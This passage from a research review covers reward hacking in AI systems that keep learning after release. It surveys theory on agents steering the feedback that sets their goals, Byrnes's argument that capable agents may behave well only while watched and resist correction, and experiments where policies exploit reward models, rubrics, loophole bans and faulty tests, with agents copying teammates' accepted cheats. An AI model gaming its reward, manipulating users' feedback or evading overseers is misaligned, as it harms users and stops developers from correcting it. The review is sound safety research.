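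The scheme still relies partly on a static reward, because the rule for changing the weights, which is to increase user satisfaction, stays the same. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that the user's feedback can be viewed as a single overall reward, with the adjustable part as a means of earning it. How well the scheme resists reward hacking therefore depends largely on whether satisfaction is harder to exploit than a step count.

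### Learning a goal while pursuing it

An agent that learns its goal from someone's answers and can affect them has a reason to prefer some answers to others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the consequences. Its running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking earns 10 points and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

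They describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each possible reward function *R* after a history *h*, which is everything the agent has done and observed. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on what kind of environment the agent is in, and the history merely provides evidence about that. In symbols,

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*),

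where the sum runs over the possible environments *μ*. The agent can find out what its goal is but can't do anything to change it.

A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, which means that the average reward function, taken over everything that might happen, is the same whichever policy the agent follows. A process that fails this condition is *riggable*. If there are two possible goals, an agent in an unriggable process cannot change its overall chance of being given each one.

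Suppose a user wants either A or B, with equal probability, and the agent can earn 10 points by achieving A or 4 by achieving B. If it asks honestly and does as it is told, it earns

½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7

points on average. If it can word the question so that the user always answers A, it earns 10. Half of its users wanted B, though. If A is worth nothing to them, the average value they receive falls from 7 to 5 while the agent's reward rises from 7 to 10. This is reward hacking, although the agent really does achieve the goal it was given.

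A process that lets the agent either ask honestly or steer the answer is riggable, because asking gives an even chance of each goal while steering makes A certain. In an unriggable process, the chance of A would stay at one half whatever the agent did, and no policy could average more than 7 points. Under the stricter condition of uninfluenceability, steering would leave the agent unsure what the user wanted, because an answer it had engineered is no evidence of that. If it then pursued A, it would expect only 5 points, compared with 7 for asking honestly.

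In a riggable process, the agent will even give up reward to steer. Suppose that manipulating the user lowers the reward by 2 points whichever goal results. Steering then earns 8 points, still more than 7, although the agent would earn 2 points more on either goal without the manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy do it.

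The main theorem shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process may not be uninfluenceable, but the theorem also shows that one can construct an uninfluenceable process, over a large enough set of possible environments, that has the same average reward function after every history and so the same best behaviour.

An unriggable learning process stops an agent from making one goal more likely, but it doesn't stop the agent from attaching goals to the wrong situations. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns reward if its side loses. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, with or without the swap. But the agent will choose to swap, because losing a chess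 game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. A banker got a reward of 10 for the money, a doctor got 1 for the stethoscope, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. For comparison, they trained a second, "counterfactual" agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked, so that nothing it did could change the goal.

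| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own score | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked over to the mother to get an answer it could already predict, because only the actual answer would fix its goal. In the second, it avoided both parents, because until it asked, it counted as undecided and got half credit for taking the money. In the third, it asked the father, who was nearer. These are toy experiments with 36 states, but the second result has an obvious parallel in a deployed system that would score worse for asking its users a clarifying question.

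In theory, the counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent told to pursue a goal written in an envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope *would* have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't affect it.

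This protection has serious drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". The protection would also remove much of what makes the fitness example attractive, because the exhausted user was reacting to something the agent had done, and an agent that ignores reactions to its own conduct can't benefit from that complaint. A goal sealed in an envelope also doesn't change when the law or the user's circumstances do. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify.

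### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that Silver and Sutton's plan would fail and that minor changes could not fix it.

Byrnes first argues that a capable agent can manipulate measurable signals. It could raise a user's fitness score by compelling them to exercise, or take their step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent meant to help someone pass a Spanish exam in five years could bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent one more signal to manipulate, since it could pressure people into giving good ratings or change them so that they showed fewer signs of distress.

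Byrnes considers the reply that the upper level would correct the reward, though he admits some uncertainty about what Silver and Sutton have in mind. On his reading, the user has a "good" button and a "bad" button, and a small learning system inside the reward function uses them to set the weights on perhaps 100 signals. Byrnes calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that if every combination of weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing between them does not help.

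The paint shaker shows what Byrnes means. Suppose it registers ten times as many steps as the late walks did, while the neglected user scores only 0.3 each for heart rate and sleep. With the corrected weights, the shaker earns 2.24 and the sensible plan 0.68. The system can lower the weight on steps, but the sensible plan wins only once that weight is below about 4 percent, and by then the reward hardly counts walking. Changing the weights can't separate real steps from false ones, because the three signals don't contain that information.

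A neural network with richer inputs might do better than a weighted sum. It could learn, for instance, that thousands of steps without any change of location are suspicious. So the snake pit is a stronger objection to a weighted sum than to the network that Silver and Sutton describe. Byrnes replies that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward changes the form of the gaming but doesn't end it, and challenges anyone who disagrees to write down the algorithm's training data and objective. This is a fair request, since Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch, but it doesn't prove that every possible answer would fail.

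The most important objection for learning after release is that trial and error stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' next correction as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while they were watching, to avoid being corrected. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well and will keep working for some time.

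An agent that cares about its current reward has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it, while an agent that cares about whatever reward it ends up with has a reason to steer the change towards a reward that is easy to get, as in the example of goals A and B. The second kind of agent doesn't resist correction, so its developers might see only smooth updates and satisfied users.

Byrnes also considers possible repairs. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, would weaken the motive for elaborate schemes but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Controlling a hostile agent by threatening to unplug it would start a contest with an opponent that keeps getting better. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, perhaps a reward that reproduces something like human social instincts, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

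### What can be said in reply

Byrnes's most alarming scenarios concern agents that can overpower people and whose motives come almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Byrnes exempted the language models of 2025 because they took most of their habits from human writing, but noted signs of worse behaviour as reinforcement learning played a larger part. The argument about steering needs much weaker assumptions, because an assistant can learn which wording gets a convenient answer without being able to overpower anyone.

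A commenter on the post suggested Silver might respond that the problem is real and the published sketch is not enough, but that researchers will be able to improve on it before AI systems can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes doubts that they will, partly because the problem may have no solution and partly because developers may misread the warnings. If an agent tried to hide dangerous behaviour and failed, developers would probably train the behaviour away and think they had fixed the problem.

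Another commenter argued that reward hacking might hold back AI capabilities. Programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, became superhuman in games whose rules left almost nothing to hack. In messier work such as research, a system that learns to write convincing but worthless papers doesn't become a great scientist, so developers would have to solve much of the hacking problem to make any progress.

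Byrnes replied that developers have a simple way round this. They could give people a reward button and tell them not to press it until they were sure the work had succeeded, or let them undo a reward they regretted. The commenter objected that bringing people back in would cancel most of the benefit of automation. But people only have to check the result, and as Byrnes pointed out, anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

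Byrnes meant this as a reason to expect powerful and dangerous agents, since the method works only until the agent can seize the button. It is also a useful remedy for systems that can't do so. If a coding assistant were rewarded only when the code still worked a month after an edit, it would gain little from trivial edits that users accept without reading. The drawback is that it would learn more slowly, because rewards would be rarer. Delay doesn't help where people can't recognise success even in hindsight. Byrnes thinks this is true of AI alignment research, because experts still disagree about which of its arguments are right.

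In the same discussion, Byrnes made the concession that best supports Silver and Sutton. Some commenters worried less about flawed rewards than about agents that draw the wrong lesson from a good one. Byrnes answered that an agent which never stops learning usually corrects such mistakes itself, as a frozen system can't, because it tries the bad plan, gets a poor reward and learns to avoid it. This fails when the action is irreversible, such as editing the reward function, or when the agent avoids certain situations and so never finds out that it was wrong about them.

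An agent might also decline to tamper with its reward. Many people refuse addictive drugs because they foresee the effects, even though the drugs would be intensely rewarding. Byrnes used this example to show that what a learner wants can differ from what its reward function would favour. Similarly, an agent trained with a reward button might come to value the button being pressed and have no interest in rewiring it. This is only modestly reassuring, since such an agent might still want control of the button.

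Neither side has experiments that bear on very capable agents. For current systems, the arguments are more compatible than they appear. Correction by users can work if users see the real consequences of what the system does and the system has little influence over their feedback. Researchers can test whether it works in practice by training some systems with fixed rewards and others with updated rewards.

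### Whether systems should learn after release at all

One objection to letting systems learn in use is that a changing reward is hard to secure, while developers can test a frozen system at length and catalogue its faults. Behdin and colleagues answer that freezing isn't safe either. They argue that as the world changes, a fixed policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. They add that a system that can learn might adapt to a new law without its developers having to train a replacement from scratch. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that a learning agent could adjust to broken hardware or a pandemic.

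Behdin and colleagues recommend constantly monitoring a system that keeps learning and having a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend deliberately disturbing its rewards and observations during development to see how it copes. Their main example of careful testing is Lyft, whose driver-matching program began learning from live results in 2021. Before using the program everywhere, the company alternated between policies in live operation and compared the outcomes. Lyft's team reported millions of extra rides a year, more than $30 million in added annual revenue and better pickup times.

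That is good evidence that continual learning can be profitable and that a company can introduce it cautiously. It is weaker evidence about safety, because assigning drivers is a narrow task in which success is easy to count, and the program can't talk a passenger into being satisfied. Behdin and colleagues also concede that regular retraining by engineers is a form of continual adaptation, but they object to people deciding when and how it happens. For those who worry about safety, that human control is the advantage of retraining, because someone can test each new version before anyone uses it.

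*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues for caution. It is the third post in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series on LessWrong, an online forum with many AI safety researchers. The first concern it raises is that developers lose control of what a model learns. Before release, they can choose the training tasks and remove those that encourage bad habits. After release, the model learns from whatever work people give it, which amounts to a new phase of training aimed at doing the job well.

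The post draws a comparison with people: those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. It also mentions an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Nobody had tampered with the reward. The agent was learning exactly what its user wanted, and the problem was the user's goal. A reward that follows user satisfaction more closely would make this worse, which is a difficulty for Silver and Sutton's plan even if nobody manipulates the feedback.

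Lasting memory makes the problem worse, because a model can save an odd conclusion it reaches about its goals through reasoning, and every copy that shares the memory will then encounter it. The post predicts that agents will reconsider their goals because those goals sometimes conflict, as honesty and helpfulness can, but it acknowledges that other researchers disagree.

The second concern is that the model would keep changing after developers had finished safety training and testing. At present, these come at the end, so they apply to the same model that people use. After months of learning, the model in use may differ a good deal from the one that passed the tests. Testers could give it invented memories in advance, but they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Repeated testing during deployment would help, but it would be expensive.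 The model might also learn dangerous material that developers had kept out of its training data, perhaps from someone who supplied it a little at a time to avoid the filters.

Each side thinks the other's preferred system becomes more dangerous over time, the frozen system because the world changes while it stays the same, and the learning system because it moves away from what its developers tested. Which risk is worse depends on the job. Learning helps a robot whose joints wear out a lot, because its body keeps changing, and its clear goal leaves little to exploit. Learning is riskier for an assistant whose reward depends on its users' approval, because it may gain more by influencing them than by keeping up with changes in the world.

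### Bounded, readable and reversible updates

The LessWrong post argues that most of the risks of learning after release are much more severe when updates are unbounded and hard to read. It favors learning that people can limit, inspect and undo, and does not call for a ban.

An update process is unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. Limiting drift from the latest release does not bound the process, because each release moves the starting point. This is how the exploit in the earlier example could take over within three releases.

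When a system stores what it learns as text, its updates are readable. A monitor can then look for worrying changes, and a filter can check what the system has stored as well as what it has seen. People can also undo an update by deleting the text, which is far harder when the lesson is spread across billions of weights. Readable memory could make a learning system easier to supervise than a frozen one, since overseers can examine the memory as well as the system's actions and reasoning.

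How much a system can learn this way is uncertain. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another post, expects written notes to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at handling them. It also reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. Byrnes, whom the LessWrong post quotes, doubts that notes could ever be enough for inventing whole new fields of knowledge, and thinks this would require changing the weights, if language models can do it at all. The post considers notes probably sufficient for most office work. But if unbounded systems prove much more capable, companies will be tempted to release them, especially once others have published similar models for anyone to download.

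If a system's whole experience is stored as text in a few files, it is easy to copy, so a bad habit or an unwanted goal can spread without anyone stealing the model's weights. Someone also has to read the files to catch such problems, and a harmful note can be hard to recognize. For example, "users rate answers higher when I sound certain" looks like harmless advice, but acting on it could make a system less honest.

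For systems that do change their weights, the post suggests regular top-up training in good character, possibly a little every day before the updated model returns to use. Developers would then shape the model last before each return, though its next day's work could change it again. Frequent updates would also let developers quickly correct a system that misbehaves in a new situation, though the post notes that methods that work for teaching skills may not work as well for teaching values.

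The same three properties would be useful in the reward function. With the three fitness weights, anyone can see that sleep counts for more than it did last month, ask why, and restore the old value. If a neural network computes the reward, the same change may be invisible. Developers could limit how far the reward moves between reviews and require a person to approve each change. The process would still be riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, because the agent's behaviour affects what that person sees. But the agent would have to mislead a reviewer who was looking for manipulation, which is harder than getting a busy user to click "good".

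## Training experiments that compare static and updated rewards

The simplest way to test an updated reward is to train copies of the same model, some with a fixed reward and some with a changing one, and compare them on questions not used in training. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Cooper* on mathematics problems with known answers.

### A reward model that learns with the policy

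The reward model in this experiment reads a problem, the correct answer and a response, and estimates how likely the response is to be right. Checking the response against the correct answer isn't always simple, because the same number can be written in many ways and can be hard to find in a page of working.

Every training step updates the policy first and the reward model second. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An ordinary program called Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the correct one, then picks out a response that is right. A second language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the new answer really is wrong. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise

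−log σ(*R*(right) − *R*(wrong)),

where *R* is the score and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is close to zero only when the right response scores far above the wrong one. Since the right response comes from the policy's latest attempts, the reward model keeps training on the kind of text it currently has to judge.

For comparison, Hong and colleagues also ran the training with the same reward model left unchanged, and with Math-Verify alone as the reward. They trained two small models and tested them on five sets of problems.

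| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B, average accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 1B, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Reward model, never updated | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Reward model, updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The table averages the five separate results for each model. Two of the paper's averages don't match those results. It gives 38.9 instead of 29.2 for Qwen with the static reward model, and 54.9 instead of 54.6 for Qwen before training. Qwen's average falls sharply with the static reward model whichever figures are used.

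With a static reward model, accuracy on one of the test sets fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent around step 120, while the reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The policy had found a way of writing answers that the reward model scored as correct whether or not they were. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

A standard benchmark would have given little warning that the static reward model could be hacked. Before training, the model judged 89.4 percent of the benchmark's responses correctly, more than several larger models did. The updated version stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout training. The two differed greatly in how well they resisted a policy trained against them. The benchmark presumably failed to show this because its responses came from models that had never learned to exploit this reward model.

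Math-Verify is also a static reward, but training on it did not collapse, probably because it rarely accepts wrong answers. In a test with 549 correct and 549 wrong responses, it rejected 204 of the correct ones but accepted only 15 of the wrong ones. Rejecting correct answers slows learning, but a policy can exploit only the wrong answers that are accepted.

The updated reward model beat Math-Verify by only about half a percentage point, and its updates relied on Math-Verify and a full set of correct answers. The experiment shows that a reliable check can protect a learned reward model, but only in a setting where the check alone works almost as well.

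A policy can also exploit a reward that a program computes. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes training on physics problems with a program that, unlike Math-Verify, gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. On one type of problem, the average reward over 100 rounds was 0.373, although no answer was exactly correct. On two others, it reached 0.664 and 0.787 while exact accuracy stayed below 7 percent. The policy had learned to give middling answers, such as a starting velocity of zero, that were often close enough to earn partial credit.

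### Rubrics rewritten during training

Many tasks people give language models have no answer key. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web and write long, cited answers, using rubrics that changed as the model learned.

Before training, a language model searches the web for material on each question and writes an initial set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. During training, the policy writes several answers to a question, and the rubric writer (GPT-4.1) reads them side by side, along with the search results and the criteria already in use. It then adds positive criteria that reward strengths the existing rubric missed, such as a relevant fact that only one answer included, and negative criteria that penalise bad habits. For example, if the policy starts copying passages word for word from its sources, which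 makes its citations look very precise, a new criterion can penalise copying.

A smaller model scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. To limit the length of the list, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same and, of the remaining added criteria, keeps only the few whose scores vary most.

Suppose eight answers all cite a source for every claim. A criterion that requires sources then has a standard deviation of zero and is dropped. Dropping it loses nothing at that step, because the training method compares answers with each other, and a point that every answer gets doesn't affect the comparison. A criterion that four of the eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible.

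But a criterion that separates answers well isn't always important. If one answer in eight contains a dangerous error, the criterion that catches it has a standard deviation of 0.33 and ranks below a criterion about taste that half the answers meet. And once the policy stops copying, the criterion against copying also drops out of the rubric, so copying could return and go unpenalized until the rubric writer notices it again.

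After fine-tuning on example answers, the model averaged 53.9 on four research benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised its average to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research product. This gain combines the benefit of reinforcement learning with any further benefit from updating the rubrics.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares its method with static rubrics. It also trains the rubric writer, whereas DR Tulu uses a fixed outside model. The policy and the rubric writer are two small sets of extra weights attached to the same base model, and training updates both at every step.

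For each medical question, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A judge model marks every answer against every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average mark. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts. The first three are higher when the rubric spreads out the answers' marks, when its criteria differ from each other, and when it resembles a rubric supplied with the training data. For the fourth, the policy revises its answers to follow the new rubric, and the reward is how much they improve when marked against the supplied rubric.

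The table below shows the results for the smaller of two models, which has 4 billion parameters. The first column is closest to the training data and the last is furthest from it.

| Training | HealthBench Hard (medical) | RaR-Medicine (medical, unseen) | MT-Bench, first turn (general conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (starting point) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| Static supplied rubrics | 15.8 | 11.4 | 6.0 |
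| OnlineRubrics (updated by an outside model) | 5.9 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| EvoRubrics | 20.8 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| EvoRubrics without supplied rubrics | 18.9 | 11.3 | 6.6 |

Training with static rubrics raised the model's score on questions like those it had trained on but lowered the other two scores in the table, which suggests that it learned to satisfy the rubrics more than to give good advice. EvoRubrics raised all three scores. When Ding and colleagues removed the supplied rubrics from the EvoRubrics reward, the model kept most of its gain on questions like the training ones, but its other two scores fell below their levels before training.

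Updating a rubric doesn't guarantee an improvement, since OnlineRubrics did worse than static rubrics on the two medical tests. The differences were smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, where EvoRubrics scored 23.0 on HealthBench Hard, static rubrics 20.5 and OnlineRubrics 20.2. When Ding and colleagues froze the rubric writer, it still beat the supplied rubrics, though by less than the full method, so part of the advantage came from having the model write rubrics at all. They ran each experiment only once. The same judge model marked the answers in training and testing, so a policy that had learned to tailor its answers to that judge would have looked better in both.

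### Penalties for exploits as they appear

Rubrics work when someone can put the criteria into words. A reward model trained on people's preferences can pick up qualities that are hard to describe, but it also picks up accidental ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept such a reward model fixed and added penalties during training. They tested the method, called Dynalize, on counselling and short stories.

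Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, each marked according to whether the reward model scored it above or below the other attempts at the same prompt. It looks for bad habits among the responses that training is reinforcing, and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every later response against the current list. The reward is

*reward model's score* − 0.5 × *number of penalties triggered*.

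A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it.

Without penalties, the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The story-writing scores fell from 58.9 to 56.0 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them. In both tasks, the policy trained without penalties scored higher on the reward model but lower on the outside benchmark.

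Many of the exploits were mundane. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. A reader given 32 replies at once can notice this repetition, but a reward model that scores them one at a time can't detect it, because nothing is wrong with a single reply that starts with "Okay".

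Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations would help by putting the repetition in the reward model's input. Another language model played the patient, and the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation. The same decline followed, with some of the same habits, and the penalties again helped. The simulated patient only kept the conversation going, and the reward still came from the fixed reward model. The experiment therefore doesn't test the riggable learning that worried Armstrong and colleagues, in which a system gains by steering the user whose reaction sets its reward.

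Another remedy is to train the reward model on its mistakes. The penalties had produced a list of exploits with examples, which Baldo and colleagues used to build about 15,000 new pairs of better and worse replies. They added these to the original 30,000 training examples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The new policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. As with Cooper, the usual accuracy test was uninformative, with the old reward model scoring 78.5 percent and the new one 78.6.

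Retraining the reward model failed for Baldo and colleagues but succeeded in Cooper. One difference is that Hong and colleagues, in Cooper, updated their reward model at every step, using the current policy's responses. Baldo and colleagues updated theirs once, using responses from an earlier policy, and then froze it, which gave the next policy a new static reward to explore.

The corrections also came from different sources. In Cooper, the two responses in a pair differed in a checkable fact. In the counselling data, a reply counted as better if it triggered no penalty and the old reward model scored it in the top quarter. The new pairs could therefore correct habits that were already penalised, but they passed on any bias in the old model that nobody had found.

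The two studies differ in how often the reward changed and in whether it relied on an answer key. They also used different tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. The penalties are some evidence that timing matters, since they changed often and prevented most of the decline without an answer key. Retraining the counselling reward model every few steps would be a better test.

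### Closing one loophole after another

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when patching continues for longer than Dynalize's 200 steps. The researchers built 72 simulated settings in which a model reads a set of rules and writes a plan for someone who has to follow them. A second model works out what the plan would achieve and scores the outcome. For 32 of the settings, the researchers used real regulations but removed later amendments, which reopened known loopholes, and they did not tell the model being trained to look for them.

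Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written ban to the rules, and any later plan that broke the ban received no reward. In the main experiment, the loopholes the policy found matched 61 percent of the real amendments, compared with 43 percent for the same model with the same growing list of bans but no changes to its weights.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings. Scores mostly peaked early, but the policy kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed only the features that the ban had mentioned, so they looked more compliant than the plans before them. The formula that scored the outcome never changed, and Liu and colleagues point out that many of the bans described how an exploit looked without addressing why it scored well.

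Patching may have worked better in Dynalize because a counselling reply loses little by not starting with "Okay", so a modest penalty is enough to remove the habit. In the simulated regulations, the loophole was often the most profitable way to do what the score rewarded, so a policy that gave up one version was still rewarded for finding another. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first exploit, but policies still found most of the loopholes.

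Limiting drift from the original model also had only a marginal effect, although it seemed to work well in the coding runs that Hochberg reanalysed. Perhaps the policy didn't need to drift far to use loopholes, because the original model could already find many of them and a plan that uses one can read much like any other plan.

The experiment was designed to keep the search going, with a bonus for any plan that beat the best score so far and bans on the old ways of doing so. The results therefore show that patches can fail to converge, but not how quickly a real product would get through them. The outcomes were also simulated, and a language model matched loopholes to amendments, though it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases.

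### Old scores and copied shortcuts

Systems that keep their weights fixed and learn through stored text or programs can also be misled by a reward from the past. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit a program that controls whether an agent is allowed to act. The system archived each version with its test scores and chose which archived version to run.

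The first version of the program checked the agent's permission before every action. Later versions saved time by storing the result and checking again only when the agent's access token changed. This was safe under the original rules and earned better scores. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which someone further up the chain could withdraw without changing the token. A program that relied on the stored result would keep acting after permission was withdrawn.

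In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program although its archive contained a correct one. The unsafe program still had the high score it had earned under the old rules. In the terms used earlier, the reward was outdated, but nobody had exploited it. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new rules and replaced the old scores, all 48 runs ended with a program that was correct on the original tests. On independently written tests, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the old scores were kept.

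The result also depends on which version of a program the system retests. In a related set of 72 runs, checking only the version the model was about to edit left 22 unsafe programs in use, the same number as with no new checks. Checking the version about to run removed all 22 on the original tests.

A correct test can still fail to stop an unsafe program, because many systems keep the current version when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current version has failed too. This happened in 14 of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, and reverting to the original program restored safety in all 14. The original was a good fallback only because it still passed the new tests. Some versions that had passed the old tests failed the new ones, so the fallback policy that Behdin and colleagues recommend would need retesting whenever the rules change.

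A shared record of past work can spread an exploit from one agent to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave more than 20,000 agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, but it could also submit honest code that failed the test or report the fault. The weights never changed, but in most of the experiments agents could read their teammates' submissions and see whether the automatic check had accepted them.

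In Vaid's tests of one OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted and 4 percent among those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Correcting the record afterwards only partly reduced copying. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because acceptance looks like permission and because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. A later rejection would remove the permission, but agents could still see the method.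 Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before acceptance than after it. Following a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 percent copied an accepted one.

How long the cheating habit lasts seems to depend on what the agent carries forward. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

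*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that exploits also spread through a memory that agents consult in later rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most affected models, and Claude Opus 5 was less affected. When a product's agents share what they have learned, someone therefore has to repair the check and also find and remove the examples that the old check approved.

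### When the evaluator and the policy go wrong together

An evaluator that learns can get worse. In the extreme case, the same model writes the answers and grades them. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Soft-SVeRL*, using instructions broken down into checklists, where the reward is the share of items the model judges it has met. A policy graded by a separate, fixed judge can raise its reward only by writing answers the judge prefers, but when the same weights write and grade the answers, training can also raise the reward by making the grading more lenient.

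The model came to approve almost every item. Its reward rose while its accuracy on an independent test of instruction-following fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent by step 400. Dash and colleagues stabilised training by continuing to train the model's marking on labelled examples and adding a penalty for approving everything.

Two separate models can have the same problem if they are rewarded for agreeing. *Sci-CoE* (2026) explains that a verifier penalized for rejecting correct solutions can avoid the penalty by using checks that nearly any solution would pass, such as whether the answer has the right format. The solver then earns high rewards whether or not its science is right.

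*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured a collapse of this kind in a model that invents programming puzzles and solves them. The model makes 16 attempts at each puzzle, and each attempt's reward is the share of the 16 that give the same answer. If all 16 agree on a wrong answer, each earns the maximum reward. Within about 200 steps, the reward was close to 1 and accuracy was close to zero.

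A filter prevented this by admitting only puzzles whose programs ran without error and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14 to 67 percent, even though the model was still rewarded only for agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 percent, even when the reward was based on the true answers, because the model filled its own training set with puzzles whose output was unpredictable. Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a simple language where every puzzle had one definite answer. Without a filter, accuracy stayed near its starting level under the true-answer reward but still collapsed under the agreement reward.

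When the filter admitted 5 percent of the faulty programs, the gap between reward and true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate validation problems held up until the filter admitted a much larger share, so an ordinary test would have missed the effect at 5 percent.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that an evaluator and a policy can settle on a shared shortcut when nothing outside the pair corrects them. A small amount of outside information may be enough to prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator would approve, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Including the known answer for 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse. Similarly, EvoRubrics lost its gains outside the training data when the supplied rubrics were removed. These results suggest regularly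 mixing a few human-checked tasks into a deployed system's training, though a mathematics answer is much easier to supply than a verdict on a counselling session.

The collapse in the meta-evaluation study appeared only because the researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. If they had stopped at the usual point, they would have reported a success. The favourable results for updated rewards come from runs that stopped at that point, on models of 1 to 35 billion parameters, mostly with one kind of task at a time. Each Dynalize run produced about 100,000 responses, so an exploit that occurs once in a million attempts had roughly a 10 percent chance of appearing.

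## What companies have observed in systems that learn from users

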